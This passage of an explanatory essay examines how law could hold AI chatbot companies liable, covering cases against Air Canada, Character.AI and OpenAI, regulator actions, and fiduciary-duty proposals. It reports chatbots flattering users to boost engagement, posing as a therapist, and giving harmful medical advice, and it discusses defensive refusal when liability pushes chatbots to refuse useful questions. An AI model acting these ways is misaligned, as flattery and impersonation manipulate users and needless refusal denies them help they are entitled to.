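His argument is stronger when applied to what companies do once they know about the problem. Microsoft researchers worked on the study of Theta, and an OpenAI employee co-wrote the review by Ibrahim and colleagues, so neither company can plausibly claim to be unaware of overreliance. Both can use training or the system prompt to change how a chatbot expresses doubt. The trials' mixed results justify caution about any particular remedy. But if a company knows that a hedge prevents mistakes and drops it because people come back slightly less often, it is making a commercial choice.

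## Can the law make companies answer to their users?

A company that drops a useful warning because it costs a few return visits usually pays nothing when somebody then acts on a wrong answer. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can change that. In the earlier worked example, switching to a cheaper model earned a company an extra 0.2 cents per answer, although it added 1 percentage point of errors and each error did $1 of harm. Suppose harmed users can now win compensation. If a share p of the added errors leads to a payment, and the average payment is D, the switch stops paying when

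0.01 × p × D > 0.2 cents,

which means when p × D is more than 20 cents. If one harmed user in ten recovers money, a payment of just over $2 is enough. If only one in a hundred does, it takes more than $20, or twenty times the harm. Hardly anyone goes to court over $20, so individual lawsuits mostly deter rare and terrible injuries. For small errors that affect many people, the threat has to come from class actions or regulators.

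### Careless advice

Users can sue for breach of contract, but they have to show that the company broke a promise, and chatbot companies promise almost nothing about accuracy. Users can instead claim negligent misstatement, which means that someone with a duty to be careful gave them false information and they were harmed by relying on it.

Jake Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada in 2024 over wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Moffatt had asked about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

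Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred companies from defending themselves by blaming an AI system's autonomy. Aaronson and Moreno cite Moffatt's case as a warning that companies can be liable for what their chatbots get wrong, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

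A claim against OpenAI over ibuprofen would be harder to win than the one against Air Canada, whose chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily have got right. ChatGPT answers questions on every subject, and OpenAI tells users to check the answers. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Defamation has different rules, but a company accused of careless advice would use the same warnings to argue that nobody could reasonably rely on the answer.

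Terms of service can also determine where a dispute is heard. OpenAI's US terms have for years sent most disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury and very limited appeals, unless the user opts out within 30 days. They also bar class actions, so a million people who lost $20 each can't easily sue together. Someone who lost $200 can still sue alone in small-claims court.

These clauses have limits. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. State governments never agreed to the terms, and neither did most of the parents who sue over a child's death. In Britain, a company can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

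### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability doesn't depend on what a company promised. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the company was careless. Lawyers often prove a defect by showing that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports her allegation that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies replied that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech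 at that stage, and she allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

No higher court has tested that reasoning, because the case ended in a settlement. ABC 17 News reports that the companies and Character.AI's founders settled with Garcia and in four other cases in January 2026, but the terms were not immediately available. The judge then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave both sides 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement compensates a family without a long trial, but it leaves other families and companies unsure what the law requires.

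The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, they will show that a safer option existed and that OpenAI knew how to build it.

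In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Cases were still being added in October, and there seems to have been no ruling on the merits. In April, a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but that ruling decided only where the case would be heard (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

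The dispute over products and speech matters even more for ordinary wrong answers than for these cases. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not liable to two people who relied on the book to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it accepted that a faulty aeronautical chart can be one, since pilots use it as a technical tool. An answer about ibuprofen resembles the mushroom book because the harm comes from a false statement, but it also resembles the chart because people ask for it in order to act on it.

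Lawyers do better challenging a design decision, such as training a model on the approval of raters with no medical knowledge, than challenging something the model said. OpenAI continues to invoke free speech. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

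A new European Union product liability directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so European courts will still have to decide whether a wrong answer from an AI service counts as a product or as information.

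### Proving that the answer caused the harm

Proving causation is probably the biggest obstacle for users. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). A jury could accept both claims and still find that the chatbot made things worse, but his parents have to prove that it did.

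Two suits from 2026 are closer to the ibuprofen example. A Florida pastor says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They argue that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This may help them get around the speech defence, because states already regulate what doctors tell patients. In both cases, a saved conversation could show what the chatbot advised, and the injury followed a specific decision.

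The man with high blood pressure might have no such evidence. Suppose 2% of people like him develop kidney damage anyway, but 3% do if a chatbot wrongly tells them that ibuprofen is fine. Among 1,000 people who get the wrong answer, 30 will have kidney damage, and the answer will have caused 10 of those cases. The chance that it caused any particular case is therefore one in three. A civil court requires proof that the answer more likely than not caused the damage, so on these statistics all 30 people lose, and the company pays nothing for the 10 injuries. Statistics alone can win such a case only if the wrong answer more than doubles the risk.

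The evidence is even thinner for emotional harm. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, found little evidence of a general causal link between design features and such harm, but concluded that the observable risks were serious enough to justify legislation.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

Consumer-protection agencies can act against a company without proving that its chatbot injured a particular person. To win a deception case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate although it was 53% accurate in tests. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without evidence.

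The FTC could prove deception in that case because Workado had published a number. This suggests that enforcement may have the side effect of encouraging vague claims, since a company that says only that its chatbot "can make mistakes" gives regulators much less to disprove.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the inquiry may have had some effect. Aaronson and Moreno note that OpenAI created an eight-person expert committee on users' well-being after the inquiry.

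The states went further in 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing, among other examples, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement.

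The states' suits deal most directly with reliability, and arbitration clauses can't stop them. OpenAI can reply that it warned users about errors, or that "trustworthy" is puffery, vague praise that courts don't treat as a factual claim. The states would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that managers knew the error rates and advertised reliability anyway.

JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January, lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, which makes smaller cases worth bringing. But most of these laws concern emotional harm, and ten have specific rules for minors, so they do little for an adult who gets bad advice about his medication. JCOTS attributes the attention to minors partly to a White House order that discouraged onerous state AI laws but exempted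 child safety.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), whose first plaintiff is Irreplaceable Education Fund, relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they object to five practices, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. The nonprofits quote the companies' own executives on the dangers.

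The statute is broad, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Advocacy groups sometimes meet this requirement by proving that they had to divert staff and funds to respond. A judge may also be reluctant to decide national technology policy under a general business law. By mid-November, no court had ruled and the companies had not filed a response.

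Under the statute, courts can order a company to stop a practice or return money, but they can't award damages for injuries. Even a complete victory would do little for someone misled about a medicine, and it might delay models that make fewer mistakes. The statute could be more useful against narrower practices. The Raines' lawyers at Edelson (2026) include deceptive business practices under it among their claims.

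### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

All these routes begin with something the company did wrong. Another proposal would give AI companies a fiduciary duty to their users, requiring them to act in users' interests from the start.

In the 2010s, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries," with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use their clients' secrets against them. Like these professionals, the companies collect sensitive information from people who can't monitor them. Balkin also saw this as an answer to the free-speech problem, since courts have long accepted rules about what professionals do with clients' information.

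Balkin was mainly concerned with data. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) extends the argument to advice. He argues that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like a trusted adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. The chatbot would have to tell users about conflicts of interest, for example if a lender that funded the company stood to gain from an answer about loans.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a more precise test. A fiduciary relationship arises when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on this. Lange argues that an AI company makes that undertaking when it designs an assistant to express concern for users and invite them to depend on it. By this test, the company probably owes no fiduciary duty to a stranger who asks a single question, but it does owe one to somebody who has used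 its general assistant for months and told it about his health.

Lange derives four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. For loyalty, he distinguishes three kinds of measurement a company might train on:

| Measurement | Lange's view |
| --- | --- |
| Signals that track whether users benefited | No conflict; loyalty requires the company to use them |
| Satisfaction ratings | An imperfect guide; disloyal if the company knows they mislead and leaves the fault because fixing it would cost engagement |
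| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | A conflict of interest |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved the last two kinds. The company trained on thumbs-up ratings, then launched the version that brought people back more often. Under a duty of loyalty, OpenAI could not have counted the return rate in favour of the launch where it conflicted with users' interests. It also wouldn't matter whether the flattery hurt anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaks her duty even if the investment does well, because the client could not rely on her judgement. A duty of loyalty would therefore remove the problem of proving causation, which defeats many lawsuits.

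Lange wants companies to eliminate such conflicts where they can. Otherwise they should neutralise them, for example by separating engagement teams from those that design training, keeping records of decisions and letting outsiders review them. If neither works, he says the company must stop the activity. He thinks neutralising conflicts is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because engagement is so closely tied to what the model is trained to do. This may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's thumbs signal was one of several, and a company can hide return rates from the people who choose between models.

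A duty of candour would require companies to announce important changes in advance, so OpenAI would have had to warn its free users that they were losing automatic reasoning, rather than leave them to discover it in the release notes. The duty of care includes finding out about harm that users can't see. Lange applies this to gradual psychological harm, but it would seem to cover error rates on medical questions too.

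### Can a company be loyal to users and stockholders?

In a 2019 article, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected that Balkin's proposal would require directors, who already owe loyalty to stockholders, to be loyal to users as well. If a company earns money by holding people's attention, what is best for users will often be worse for investors. Khan and Pozen expected that a duty to users would either be too weak to matter or require the company to abandon its business model. They also feared that it would make dominant platforms look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

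Balkin replied that directors must run a company within the law. If a statute puts users' interests first in certain matters, directors don't betray stockholders by obeying it, any more than they do by paying taxes. Another legal scholar, Andrew Tuch, added in 2021 that many corporations, such as large investment managers, already owe fiduciary duties to their clients while their directors answer to stockholders.

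These replies address the legal conflict but not the commercial one. A company with a strong financial incentive to be disloyal will look for the least demanding interpretation of its duty, and regulators will struggle to monitor millions of conversations. How serious this problem is depends on how the company makes money. When Khan and Pozen wrote, Facebook got nearly all its revenue from advertising. OpenAI gets most of its revenue from paying customers, so a duty of loyalty would threaten much less of its income. The objection still applies in full to a companion app whose revenue depends on long conversations.

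Lange accepts that the objections to Balkin's broad version are serious and responds by narrowing the duty to assistants that people use over time. He proposes this narrower duty as a supplement to regulation and competition policy.

### How doctors, lawyers and financial advisers manage

Professionals with fiduciary duties also work for money. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

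| Adviser | Typical pay | An example of what loyalty requires | Can a contract remove liability for bad advice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Fee for each service | Tell patients about a financial interest in their treatment | Courts rarely allow it |
| Lawyer | Hourly fee or a share of the winnings | Don't act for clients with conflicting interests without their informed consent | Not in advance, unless the client has a separate lawyer |
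| Investment adviser | Percentage of the client's savings | Remove conflicts, or disclose them fully and get consent | The federal duty can't be waived |
| AI company | Subscriptions, advertising, usage fees | No general duty of loyalty | Often, as far as the law allows |

The legal profession has the most drastic solution to the conflict between serving clients and pleasing investors. Nearly every state bars outside investors from owning law firms. AI companies couldn't copy this, because they need investors to pay for their computing.

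Automated investment services are a better comparison, because they also use software to give many people cheap advice. In 2022 the brokerage Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges over one such service. Schwab had advertised it as free of advisory fees while keeping part of customers' money in cash, from which Schwab's bank profited. According to the regulator, Schwab's own data showed that holding this cash would reduce customers' returns under most market conditions. Schwab did not admit wrongdoing. The case shows that a duty of loyalty can apply to software run by a listed company, and that a regulator can find a conflict of interest that customers would hardly have noticed.

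Such duties reduce the temptation to exploit clients but don't remove it. The surgeons in Ticino had professional duties to their patients, but still seem to have operated more readily on the general public than on doctors and their families. Professions also combine these duties with exams, insurance and disciplinary boards, but AI companies have no equivalent of a professional licence that they could lose.

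### What it would cost

Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that patients don't need. Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated in 2010 that this "defensive medicine" cost the United States about $46 billion a year. The easiest way for a company to protect itself from lawsuits over its chatbot is to have the chatbot refuse to answer.

Suppose a correct answer about a medicine is worth $2 to the person who asks, a wrong one does $20 of harm, and a chatbot is right 95% of the time. The average user gains

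0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $20 = $0.90.

If the company had to pay for all the harm, each answer would cost it $1 in compensation. It might earn only a fifth of a cent in advertising from a free user, which is almost none of the answer's benefit. It would therefore stop answering, and users would be 90 cents worse off per question on average. Because the service is free, the company can't cover the compensation by raising fees, as a doctor can with insurance.

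A duty of reasonable care causes less of this than liability for every error, because a company that tests its answers properly doesn't have to pay for honest mistakes. Erickson similarly points out that nobody expects fiduciaries to be perfect. He also wants a chatbot to warn people about risks such as vaping without refusing to discuss them, though he admits it is hard to say which harms the chatbot should prevent. A company worried about lawsuits would probably have its chatbot refuse when in doubt.

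Erickson responds to the complaint about cost by saying that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, and that the AI industry has plenty of money. The largest companies do. The $4.4 million a year estimated earlier for checking answers is trivial for OpenAI, but it is 44% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales. Lawmakers could exempt small providers, but some of them run apps that send users pleas to stay.

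A duty of loyalty, limited to conflicts of interest, would avoid most of these drawbacks. A company could stop choosing its models by how often users return, and it wouldn't have to refuse any questions to do so. Small companies could make this change as cheaply as large ones. But a duty of loyalty wouldn't help a user whose chatbot made a mistake about ibuprofen that had nothing to do with a conflict of interest. That user would need a duty of care, which is more likely to make the chatbot refuse to answer.
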